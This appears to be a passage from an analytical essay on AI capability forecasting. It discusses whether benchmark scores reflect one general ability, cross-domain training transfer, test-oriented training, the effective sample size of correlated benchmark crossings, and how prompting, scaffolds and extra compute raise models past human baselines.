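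A better test would be whether scores on a task that models had never trained for followed the general dimension. Burnham points out that outsiders don't know what models have trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to such a test with three tests that psychologists use to examine patients, including one in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens without checking any box needlessly. Scores on these tests were positively correlated with scores on ordinary benchmarks, but models did much worse when the tests used pictures. On the box search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added text to the images, while 11 people who could see their previous moves averaged 0.98. A model's general level partly predicted its scores on these tests, but did not guarantee that it would do well on a version that people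 find easy.

Creativity may be another partly separate ability. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative fields and found that one factor explained 81.5 percent of the variance. The factor remained after the researchers removed the part predictable from a measure of abstract reasoning, which suggests that creativity is more than abstract reasoning. This doesn't rule out a deep world, because a single reasoning measure captures general ability imperfectly, so some of that ability would remain after the adjustment.

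### Training in one field and testing in others

Correlations between scores can't show why they rise together, but researchers can test this by training a model in only one field and then testing it in others. Scores should rise in nearly every field if they share a deep cause, but only in the trained field if the correlation is contingent.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on math problems alone. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a program checking its final answers. Another learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives average scores, in percent, on three groups of four tests.

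| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, common sense, following instructions, spotting false statements | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement on the other reasoning tests, but their four scores average 51.0.)

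Reinforcement learning on math raised other reasoning scores by 21 points, almost as much as it raised math scores. Imitation also improved reasoning but seriously hurt performance outside reasoning. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern in more than 20 existing models and attribute it to how much each method changes the model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the odds among answers the model already produces, which leaves most of the model's behavior unchanged, whereas imitation pulls the model toward text that another model wrote.

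The reinforcement result is weaker evidence for a deep world than it first appears. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The copy trained by imitation gained even more on that test, so both copies may mostly have learned to give answers in a form the test could score. Without that test, the gain from reinforcement is about 10 points.

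Answer format often confounds these experiments. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and then took a standard math test. Scores rose from 13 percent for the original model to 55 percent after imitation learning and 65 percent after reinforcement learning. Most of the first gain came from learning to present answers correctly. The 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of transfer, though only from one kind of math to another.

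Other experiments found that math training slightly lowered some scores outside math. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), 100 steps of reinforcement learning on math raised math scores by 1.7 points and lowered scores in other fields by 0.3 points. The gap grew with more training, then leveled off after the model had seen every problem once. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey, reports an experiment in which math training raised logic puzzle scores by 13 percent but lowered coding scores by 3 percent, and coding training lowered math scores by about the same amount. Huan and colleagues, by contrast, saw coding scores rise by 11 points after math training, so no single figure describes how much math training transfers.

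The most informative design is to train a separate copy of a model in each of several fields and test every copy in all of them. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning to train each copy on 5,000 problems from one field. The table shows how many percentage points each copy gained.

| Trained on | Math test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
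|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Math scores rose by 18 to 26 points whatever the model had trained on. Logic and puzzle scores rose greatly only when the model trained on those tasks directly. The science results are harder to interpret because the model started at about 10 percent on a test with four choices per question. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so some of the gain must again be due to format.

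Logic training added 24 points in math, while math training added only 9 in logic. That difference would be strange if the fields simply shared abilities, as in Thomson's account. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of math in pretraining, so practice at any kind of reasoning was enough to draw out what it had learned. It had probably seen far fewer logic problems like these, which involve working out who is lying and who is telling the truth. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from 92,000 training problems in six fields. Reinforcement learning draws out existing knowledge in math, coding and science, and is more likely to build new skill in fields that are rare in the pretraining text.

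On this account, even the broad gains in math are not quite what we would expect in a deep world, because they depend on someone having put a lot of math into the original training text. A developer can't count on the same gain in a field with little written material.

Training a model in one field can also make it worse in another. A copy that Yang and colleagues trained on science scored 38 percent on the science test, but only 25 percent after further training on math. A copy trained on math first and then science scored 41 percent on the science test. Training on everything at once mostly avoided the problem. A single model trained on math, science and logic together scored 80, 40 and 95 percent, compared with 83, 38 and 88 percent for three models trained on one field each. Developers in a contingent world could therefore train one model in many fields with little loss of performance,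 and to outsiders the result would look like general ability.

The logic result also shows that progress can be fast even for some skills that need their own training, so separate training does not necessarily mean slow progress. The model went from 21 to 98 percent in a single training run on 5,000 problems. Logic puzzles are unusually well suited to such training, because a program can generate as many as anyone wants and check every answer. A field such as courtroom argument has neither advantage.

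The models in these experiments are small by current standards, and larger ones might transfer more. Every experiment also starts from a pretrained model, so the results only show whether later training transfers. If a deep general ability exists, it most likely comes from pretraining, and every copy of the model would already have it. Burnham notes that the evidence for such an ability looked strongest when models trained only to predict web text began to beat specialized systems at one language task after another.

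### Training on material that resembles the tests

For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple pretrained more than 500 models on different selections of web text. For some models, they kept only the tenth of the text that most resembled example questions from ten standard benchmarks. They took these examples only from the practice questions published with each benchmark and removed text that overlapped with the tests.

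The selected text gave the same scores as a good general-purpose selection with 2.1 times less computing power. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, that saving equals about six months of growth. But targeting those ten benchmarks reduced the models' broader ability. When the researchers instead chose text that resembled 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat the general-purpose selection on the original ten. So the choice of text shapes what a model is good at, as in a contingent world, but a sufficiently varied choice also helps with tests that nobody targeted. Larger models did best with a wider selection of text, which suggests that narrow targeting becomes less useful as models grow.

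Companies have good reason to prepare models for well-known tests. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect of this preparation in 56 models. With equal computing power, models from after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, and by 19 points on a test of school math. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, and the newer models' lead shrank to half a point on both tests.

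The newer models had mostly practiced the kind of task, which is different from cheating by seeing the actual test questions. On two other benchmarks, they had a clear lead only after the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and the models do answer more questions correctly. But some of the shared rise in scores during this period came from practice at taking tests, and some models probably crossed human baselines earlier than they would have on unfamiliar work. The comparison holds computing power fixed, so its result doesn't apply to the progress that came from using more of it.

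Competition makes this hard to stop. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves mathematically that current benchmarks have no stable outcome, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own strategy. If testers trained every model for each test before scoring it, there would be one stable outcome under mild conditions, and it would rank models by underlying quality.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without extra training for each test. Without the extra training, a pair of benchmarks ranked two models in the same order about 76 percent of the time on average, ignoring ties. With it, the figure rose to about 88 percent, and a single component accounted for 86 percent of the variance in scores. Models that predicted text better after pretraining alone also tended to score higher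 after training for a test.

This is the best evidence that the scores have a deep common cause. Once models have all had the same preparation, much of the apparent variety in what they are good at disappears, and what remains looks like one general potential that comes from pretraining. The sample exaggerates this somewhat, because its models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones will score higher on most tests because of size alone. But the component's share was even higher (93 percent) within a single family of models.

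Even if a model has deep potential, its results can depend on whether somebody has collected training examples. Zhang and colleagues could only use benchmarks that came with at least 1,000 of them, so somebody had already done this for every task they studied. Where nobody has, a model's potential may go largely unused until somebody does. When AI crosses the human range in that kind of work could then depend less on how good the best models are than on how long it takes to gather examples and find a way to grade them.

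## How many independent observations one model release provides

If a new model passes ten human baselines on the day it comes out, a forecaster could count ten crossings or one. The choice greatly affects comparisons between the records from before and after foundation models. Each of the six earlier case histories involved a separately built system, whereas a single release can account for ten of the dozens of benchmark crossings since.

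### Counting correlated observations

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as a set of correlated ones. The formula is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here n is the number of observations and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between any two of them. The term (n − 1)ρ is, on average, an observation's total correlation with the others. Statisticians call the whole denominator the design effect. It equals 1 when ρ is 0, so every observation counts in full, and rises to n when ρ is 1, so the whole set counts as one observation.

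The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each observation has variance σ², the average of n independent observations has variance σ²/n. A positive correlation ρ between each pair raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, because errors in the same direction don't cancel. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations whose average would have this same variance.

Even a small correlation between responses can greatly reduce the number of independent observations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users, used 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, or about 25 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. That gives a design effect of about 5, so the 8,830 responses were worth about 1,716 independent ones.

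Benchmark scores are far more correlated than that. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The formula then gives 17 / (1 + 16 × 0.73), or about 1.3 independent observations. (Epoch AI also gives the number of benchmarks as 15, which gives the same result.) The table shows that adding more benchmarks barely increases this number.

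| Number of benchmarks | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 17 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between benchmarks. Choosing benchmarks from different subjects barely raises this limit. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as math or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Even the lower correlation limits the effective sample size to about 1.5. In its newsletter, Epoch AI interprets this pattern as evidence of "a common factor driving AI capabilities."

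The correlation of 0.73 is probably too high for models from the same period. Some benchmarks have scores for models released years apart, and a 2025 model will beat one from 2019 on almost any test, which raises the correlation. Epoch AI points this out itself. But even if the correlation were 0.5, the 17 benchmarks would count as fewer than two independent observations.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a similar result with a different method. It estimates how many equally important, unrelated dimensions would produce the observed spread of scores. If all pairs of tests are equally correlated, this measure reduces to the formula above with ρ² in place of ρ, so Epoch AI's benchmarks would count as about 1.8 independent ones. Across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, six benchmarks were equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the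 MMLU academic test, were equivalent to 1.1.

Among the strongest models on that leaderboard, the six benchmarks counted as about 2.7 independent observations, compared with 1.6 for the tier below. Sha and Zhao think the difference arises because developers train the strongest models in more varied ways. The strongest models set the crossing dates, so the evidence from these models may overlap a little less than the overall figures imply.

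### Scores and traversal times

The 1.3 describes how scores vary from model to model. A forecast of general AI depends instead on how the time AI takes to cross the human range varies from field to field, which can be completely unrelated to the variation between models.

Suppose new models' scores rise by 10 points a year on a math test and 2 points a year on a law test, and the human range covers 40 points on each. The two tests rank all models in the same order, so ρ is 1 and the formula counts them as one observation. But AI takes 4 years to cross the human range in math and 20 years in law. A forecaster who predicted the law result from the math result alone would be wrong by 16 years, so the law result adds a lot of information.

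If one company's models are best at math and another's are best at law, a math test and a law test may rank models very differently. The best available models could still cross the human range on both tests in four years.

For traversal times, ρ has to measure how much the fields crossed by one technology resemble each other, compared with fields crossed by another. Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare patients from several clinics. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* gives the standard definition as

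ρ = b / (b + w),

where b is the variance between clusters (clinics) and w is the variance within them. With technologies in place of clinics, w is the variation among fields that foundation models have crossed, and a forecaster can begin to estimate it. Estimating b takes several technologies that each crossed many fields, and foundation models are the only clear example. The forecaster therefore has to guess ρ. Ten crossings count as 3.6 observations if it is 0.2 and as 1.3 if it is 0.73.

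### Crossings dated to release day

Developers and testers usually run many benchmarks on a model around its release, so recorded crossings of the human range cluster at release dates even if the abilities changed at other times.

Suppose a developer releases one model on January 1, 2025 and the next on January 1, 2026, and the human baseline is 50 points in both chemistry and law. The chemistry score rises from 49 to 61, and the law score rises from 39 to 51. The record dates both crossings to January 1, 2026. If the scores the developer could achieve rose steadily over the year, chemistry passed 50 after one month and law after eleven, so the record misses a ten-month gap. If ten abilities had crossed at random times during the year, the record would still show the same date for all of them, on average six months after the actual crossings.

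An error of up to a year at either end is small compared with the 49 years that AI took to cross the human range in chess, but large compared with the 29 months that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimated between the average person and the domain expert. The lab's fitted trend line reduces this problem. Infrequent releases can also make steady progress look like a jump.

The bunching was worst in 2023. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capabilities index for 352 days, from March 14, 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. The 17 models that led after that, through June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes of leader were too small to distinguish from measurement error, so the gaps between clear improvements are somewhat longer. Even so, the spacing of releases now leaves the date of a crossing uncertain by weeks or a few months, down from most of a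 year.

### Shared ancestors and shared errors

More frequent releases give better dates, but they don't give independent cases if each model inherits most of its abilities from earlier ones. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) used methods from genetics to work out which models are related. The researchers treated the opening of a text as a gene and a model's continuation as its variant of that gene. Each model continued each of 128 openings 32 times, and the researchers compared the first four characters of the continuations. From the similarities they built family trees for 111 open and 45 closed models, which largely matched the relationships developers had disclosed.

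The similarities also helped predict benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues tested those predictions on whole model families they had left out of the fitting, because scores within a family can be so similar that fitting on some of its models would reveal the scores of the others.

Counting models can greatly overstate the number of separate origins. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the same 7-billion-parameter design. Developers had trained only six from scratch, and the other 15 descended from those six. One descendant, a coding model, differed more from its parent than two unrelated models differed from each other, so measuring how much two models differ isn't always enough to detect descent.

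Models with no known common ancestor also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered incorrectly. In a set of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a second set, of 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after adjusting for company and design. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent of their shared mistakes, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

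Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A question with one tempting wrong answer will mislead unrelated models and people alike, so human forecasters provide a useful baseline. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough because the human figures come from different questions.

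Models from different companies probably behave alike partly because they train on much of the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models from different companies about the world's writing systems and found that all four erred in the same direction on the same features. It attributes these shared errors to the web text they all learned from. Methods also spread between companies, because researchers read each other's papers and change jobs. If models from three companies pass the same exam within a few months, the later two add much less evidence about how fast AI can improve than they would if the three projects were unconnected.

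### Tests written near the human level

A test that every model fails or every model passes is of little use, so researchers have good reason to write tests on which current models get some answers right but score below people. AI is likely to cross the human baseline on such tests soon after they appear.

Suppose AI will pass experts in ten fields at two-year intervals, from 2024 to 2042. In 2024, researchers write benchmarks only for fields where AI seems less than five years from passing experts. They will eventually record crossings in 2024, 2026 and 2028, and a reader will conclude that AI passes experts in most fields within about four years. In fact, half of the ten fields take until after 2032. Writing a hundred more tests in the same three fields would make the conclusion look firmer but no more accurate. The formula for effective sample size doesn't help either, because it corrects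 for overlap among the chosen cases but not for the omission of the others.

Tests written this late also can't show how long models took to get near the human level.

Some tests have the opposite bias, such as the ones the Policy Lab removed from its scale, which are easy for people and hard for models. Nobody has tested models on a random sample of human work, so it's hard to know how far the two biases cancel out.

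### Counting releases and families

A simple way to avoid overcounting is to treat all results from one release, or one family of models, as a single observation. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends a similar rule for repeated measurements of the same person, because researchers rarely know ρ, the correlation between those measurements, precisely. In its example, 600 measurements come from 30 people and ρ is 0.60, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 48. Counting each person once is therefore a little too cautious, but counting every measurement overstates the effective sample size by more than 12 times.

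The rule can weaken conclusions about other models when there are few families. *Repetition, Not Length* (2026) tested whether speech-generating models lose count when text repeats. All six models did, each with a gap of at least 60 percentage points between repeated and ordinary text. But the six belonged to only three families, and under the study's most cautious assumptions there was still a one-in-25 chance that a fourth family would show no such gap. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers who have very few independent models to describe the models they tested and not to generalize to others.

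Clustered standard errors are less drastic, since they keep every observation and widen the error bars to account for correlation between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to use them for AI tests. The method takes each pair of questions in the same group and multiplies their deviations from the average score. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive, and adding them to the usual calculation raises the standard error. If the questions are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the standard error stays about the same.

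One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the clustering of questions by passage made the standard error about three times larger, so the questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A similar adjustment made the standard error 1.9 times larger on a math test that asks the same 250 questions in ten languages.

The same calculation would work for a list of crossings, with releases in place of passages, but it needs many groups. *GYROval* (2026) gives a usual minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 models, according to the paper, a test meant to have a 5 percent false alarm rate has a rate of 8 to 12 percent. GPT-4 and the 17 models that later led Epoch AI's index make 18 groups, and any family ties among them would reduce the number of independent groups.

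Anthropologists have dealt with related cases for much longer. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented data on marriage customs in 350 cultures as evidence that societies develop in a general sequence. Francis Galton objected that cultures can resemble each other because they share an ancestor or copied a neighbor, so the 350 cultures were not independent cases. *From Text to Thought* gives Italy and Spain as a modern example, since Italian and Spanish share about 80 percent of their vocabulary.

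Correcting for non-independent observations can change results substantially. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) reanalyzed 12 published correlations between characteristics of nations. After they controlled for geography and shared ancestry, half were compatible with no relationship. They also simulated unrelated variables that were each similar in neighboring nations. When the similarity was strong, standard methods found a relationship between the variables up to 77 percent of the time.

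Adding a label for each language family did not fix this in the simulations. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that such labels treat all members of a family as equally related. Researchers can do better by giving the statistical model a full tree, or a table of how closely each pair of languages is connected. Trees like those in *PhyloLM* could be used in the same way for language models. A tree would still miss methods that one company copies from another, so a forecaster would also need a table for borrowing, much as Claessens and colleagues used both language and distance.

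*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that pooling model families makes an average more precise but can hide real differences between them. For example, if one company's models take twice as long as another's to cross the human range in law, the average time will be wrong for both companies.

### What a joint crossing is evidence of

Treating a release as one observation discards the important fact that the crossings happened together. GPT-4, for example, passed the median test-taker on six of the ten exams where GPT-3.5 had been below the median and GPT-4's position relative to the median was clear.

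If crossing dates in different fields were unrelated and spread evenly over five years, each of the ten exams would have a one-in-five chance of a crossing date in the year or so between the two models. The chance of six or more crossings in that period would be about 0.6 percent. If the dates were spread over two years, it would be 38 percent. The result is surprising only to someone who expected widely scattered dates, as a forecaster relying on the game histories would have.

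In the old record, no single system crossed two of the human ranges. Four of the six crossings relied on neural networks, but each needed its own program and training. When one system does cross more than one range, that doesn't show what the common cause is, but any common cause weakens the assumption that fields advance on separate schedules.

A high correlation also makes the new record more useful for some forecasts. Suppose traversal times have a total variance of 1, with 0.73 due to the technology and 0.27 due to the field. A forecaster averages the traversal times of ten fields that foundation models have crossed and uses that average to predict the time for an eleventh. The technology is the same in all eleven, so its effect cancels, and the prediction has an error variance of 0.27 × (1 + 1/10), or about 0.30. If the fields had been independent, it would have been 1.1.

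The benefit disappears if a different technology crosses the eleventh field. The forecaster is then uncertain about the effects of both technologies, and the error variance rises to 2 × 0.73 + 0.30, or about 1.76. The ten crossings are therefore much better than independent evidence if the same technology crosses the eleventh field, but much worse if a different one does. Even with the same technology, the benefit depends on the eleventh field resembling the first ten, which is doubtful for physical work and other work that benchmark writers have mostly avoided.

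A forecaster who expects foundation models to cross the rest of the human range can give their joint crossings a lot of weight, at least for work similar to what has been tested. A forecaster who expects some new method has only one earlier general technology to learn from, however many baselines its models have passed. The old record would not be much larger for that purpose, because its six cases come mainly from two methods, search and neural networks, and might count as only two or three observations when counted by method.

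## Crossings that came from better use of a trained model

People keep finding ways to get better work from a model after its release. *Elicitation* means improving a trained model's performance with prompts, tools, surrounding software or more computation when it runs, without training it further. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended on elicitation. Counting crossings by release treats a model's abilities as fixed on that day, so it may give the wrong date when elicitation takes a model past a human baseline.

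### From one prompt to many attempts

The simplest method is to put a few solved problems in the prompt before the new one, so that the model continues the pattern. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed early results from this and other methods. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 given solved examples outscored the 175-billion-parameter version without them. On two other tests, the examples helped only about as much as doubling the model's size. They did little for the smallest models.

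Chain-of-thought prompting, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, adds the reasoning to each worked example in the prompt, so the model writes out its own steps before answering. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it often fails when it has to answer a five-step problem immediately. If it writes down the result of each step, it can use that result in the next. On grade-school math problems, Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better with this method than the 540-billion-parameter version did without it. Gains on most common-sense tests were smaller, perhaps because those questions need fewer steps. The written reasoning can also be ten times as long as the answer, which makes the model more expensive to use.

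Another approach is to have the model answer the same question many times and take the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a question right 40 percent of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 percent of the time. In a large enough sample, the right answer will be the most common. But if one wrong answer comes up 45 percent of the time, this method will select that answer almost every time.

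Voting also requires answers that match exactly, so it works better for numbers than for essays. For other work, a judge has to pick the best attempt. In one early system, a model wrote 100 solutions to each math problem, and a copy trained to recognize correct solutions chose among them. This took about 200 times as much compute as a single answer. More attempts stop helping when the judge can't distinguish good ones from bad ones.

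Tools help with tasks that a model does badly even after many attempts. Toolformer, a small model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other programs, beat GPT-3 on tests of arithmetic, facts and dates, although GPT-3 was trained with 20 times as much computation. Toolformer got no better at translation, even though it could call a translation program. Learning to call the tools took extra training, about 0.1 percent of the original computation, so the gains did not come purely from better use of a fixed model.

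A *scaffold* is software built around a model, and it can combine all these methods. It gives the model tools, keeps notes for it and lets it try again after a failure. One 2023 scaffold that wrote, tested and revised code let GPT-3.5 outscore GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt on a programming test, at about 80 times the usual cost per problem.

### Gains measured in training computation

A 10-point gain in math is hard to compare with a 10-point gain in programming, so Davidson and colleagues convert each gain into the extra training computation that would have produced it. They measure the score of a model trained with computation C when it uses the new method. They then estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to reach the same score without the method. The *compute-equivalent gain* is C′/C.

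Google trained both versions of PaLM on the same amount of text, so the training computation was proportional to the number of parameters. The smaller version with chain-of-thought prompting beat the larger one without it, so C′/C is at least 540/62, or about 9. If a developer's training computation grows fourfold a year, a ninefold gain equals about 19 months of growth.

Most of the methods in the review had gains above 5, and some were above 20. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' experiments and don't put much confidence in any single one. When they repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with more recent models, the gains were smaller.

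A gain of 9 on math problems doesn't make a model as good at other tasks as one trained with nine times the computation, because more training computation usually helps in many fields, while a calculator only helps with arithmetic. The measure also fails for tasks that a model can't attempt without a scaffold, such as running chemistry equipment, because the model has no score without the scaffold for comparison.

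### Scaffolds on software tasks

Software engineering has the most same-model comparisons, because many groups run the same models in different scaffolds. In each task, the model edits a real program's code, and automatic tests check the result. The table compares mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that leaves most of the planning to the model, with the scaffold that each model's developer built. Scores are percentages of tasks solved. The first three rows come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, and the last two from *SWE-Serve* (2026), which introduced its own test.

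| Model | Test | Minimal scaffold | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 52.8 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 64.9 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 73.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | SWE-Serve | 75.5 | 69.8 |

The top three models, all from 2025, gained between 2 and 11 points from a more elaborate scaffold, while the two 2026 models gained nothing. Developers have probably trained newer models to do much of what scaffolds used to do, such as planning and recovering from mistakes. The comparison is rough, because the survey's settings don't always match and SWE-Serve has only 53 tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a larger effect for Grok 4, another 2025 model, which gained 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when switched to its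 developer's scaffold.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran a larger experiment, with three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95 percent of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a difference. But the scaffold did affect cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. (A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word.)

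A scaffold can also lower a model's score. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a coding model scored 66.6 percent with no scaffold and 39.6 percent in one that limited it to ten steps. Raising the limit to 75 steps brought the score back up to 63.5 percent. Anyone who saw only the ten-step result would have badly underestimated the model.

Different scaffolds also fail on different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each solve every task in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, if somebody picked the best scaffold for each task. Users couldn't score 100 percent in practice, because nobody can pick that well in advance. But the result means that no single failure on this test proved the model incapable of the task.

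### How far more computation helps

The most systematic measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with far more tokens per task than testers usually allow. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the software replaced the older part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it was told whether each one was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the token budget.

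| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

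The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised software scores by about 25 percent.

By contrast, models gained almost nothing from over 600 times the usual computing budget on HealthBench, where they give medical advice and can't test whether it works. AISI finds that more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

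McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of the submitted answers was right, which makes the models look better than they are. On HealthBench, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model was told which answers were wrong, but only 9 when it wasn't. The lower figure is fairer for dating a crossing, unless the human test-takers could also keep trying until they were right.

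Extra computation doesn't make up for weak training either. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models mostly stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones. AISI estimates that one simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Every model would have failed a test with a lower limit, which would have hidden how close each one was to succeeding.

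### Human baselines passed only with heavy elicitation

OSWorld tests whether an AI can do ordinary computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. People solve about 72.4 percent of the tasks, the figure the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used for its skilled generalist. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows how close one model could get to that level without new training.

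GPT-5 solved 48.8 percent of the tasks in an existing scaffold that used one layer of software to plan and another to act. Removing the planning layer raised the score to 57.9 percent, and letting the model write code when clicking was inefficient raised it to 62.6 percent. The researchers then ran GPT-5 ten times on every task. Software summarized what each run had changed on the screen, and a model compared the summaries and chose one run. This raised the score to 69.9 percent, which was still below the human baseline.

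The system passed the human score only when it used a second model. With five runs from GPT-5 and five from Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 72.6 percent, against 72.36 percent for humans. The margin is less than one task out of 361, which shows rough equality at best. The system also had ten attempts at each task and a judge, which the human participants did not. One GPT-5 run cost about $0.72 per task, so ten runs cost over $7 before judging.

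When GPT-5 made four attempts at each task, at least one was right on 74.7 percent of tasks, but the judge chose a right one on only 66.5 percent. A better judge could therefore have taken GPT-5 past the human baseline with no change to the model attempting the tasks. The narrow margin soon mattered less because newer models scored higher. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reports 77.3 percent for GPT-5.2 combined with a search program.

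ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples, is a similar case. The company Poetiq built a refinement loop, in which a model proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and tries again. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 percent. ARC Prize verified the 54 percent and put the cost at $30 per puzzle. At the time, the best commercial model without such a loop scored 37.6 percent at $2.20 per puzzle.

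The average human test-taker scores 60 percent on ARC Prize's benchmark. GPT-5.2 by itself scored 52.9 percent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. It scored 75 percent when run in Poetiq's loop, and The Decoder notes that the company had given the model no special training. Poetiq reported that figure itself, and it doesn't come from ARC Prize's official test set, so the two scores may not be fully comparable. If they are, GPT-5.2 passed the human average only with the loop.

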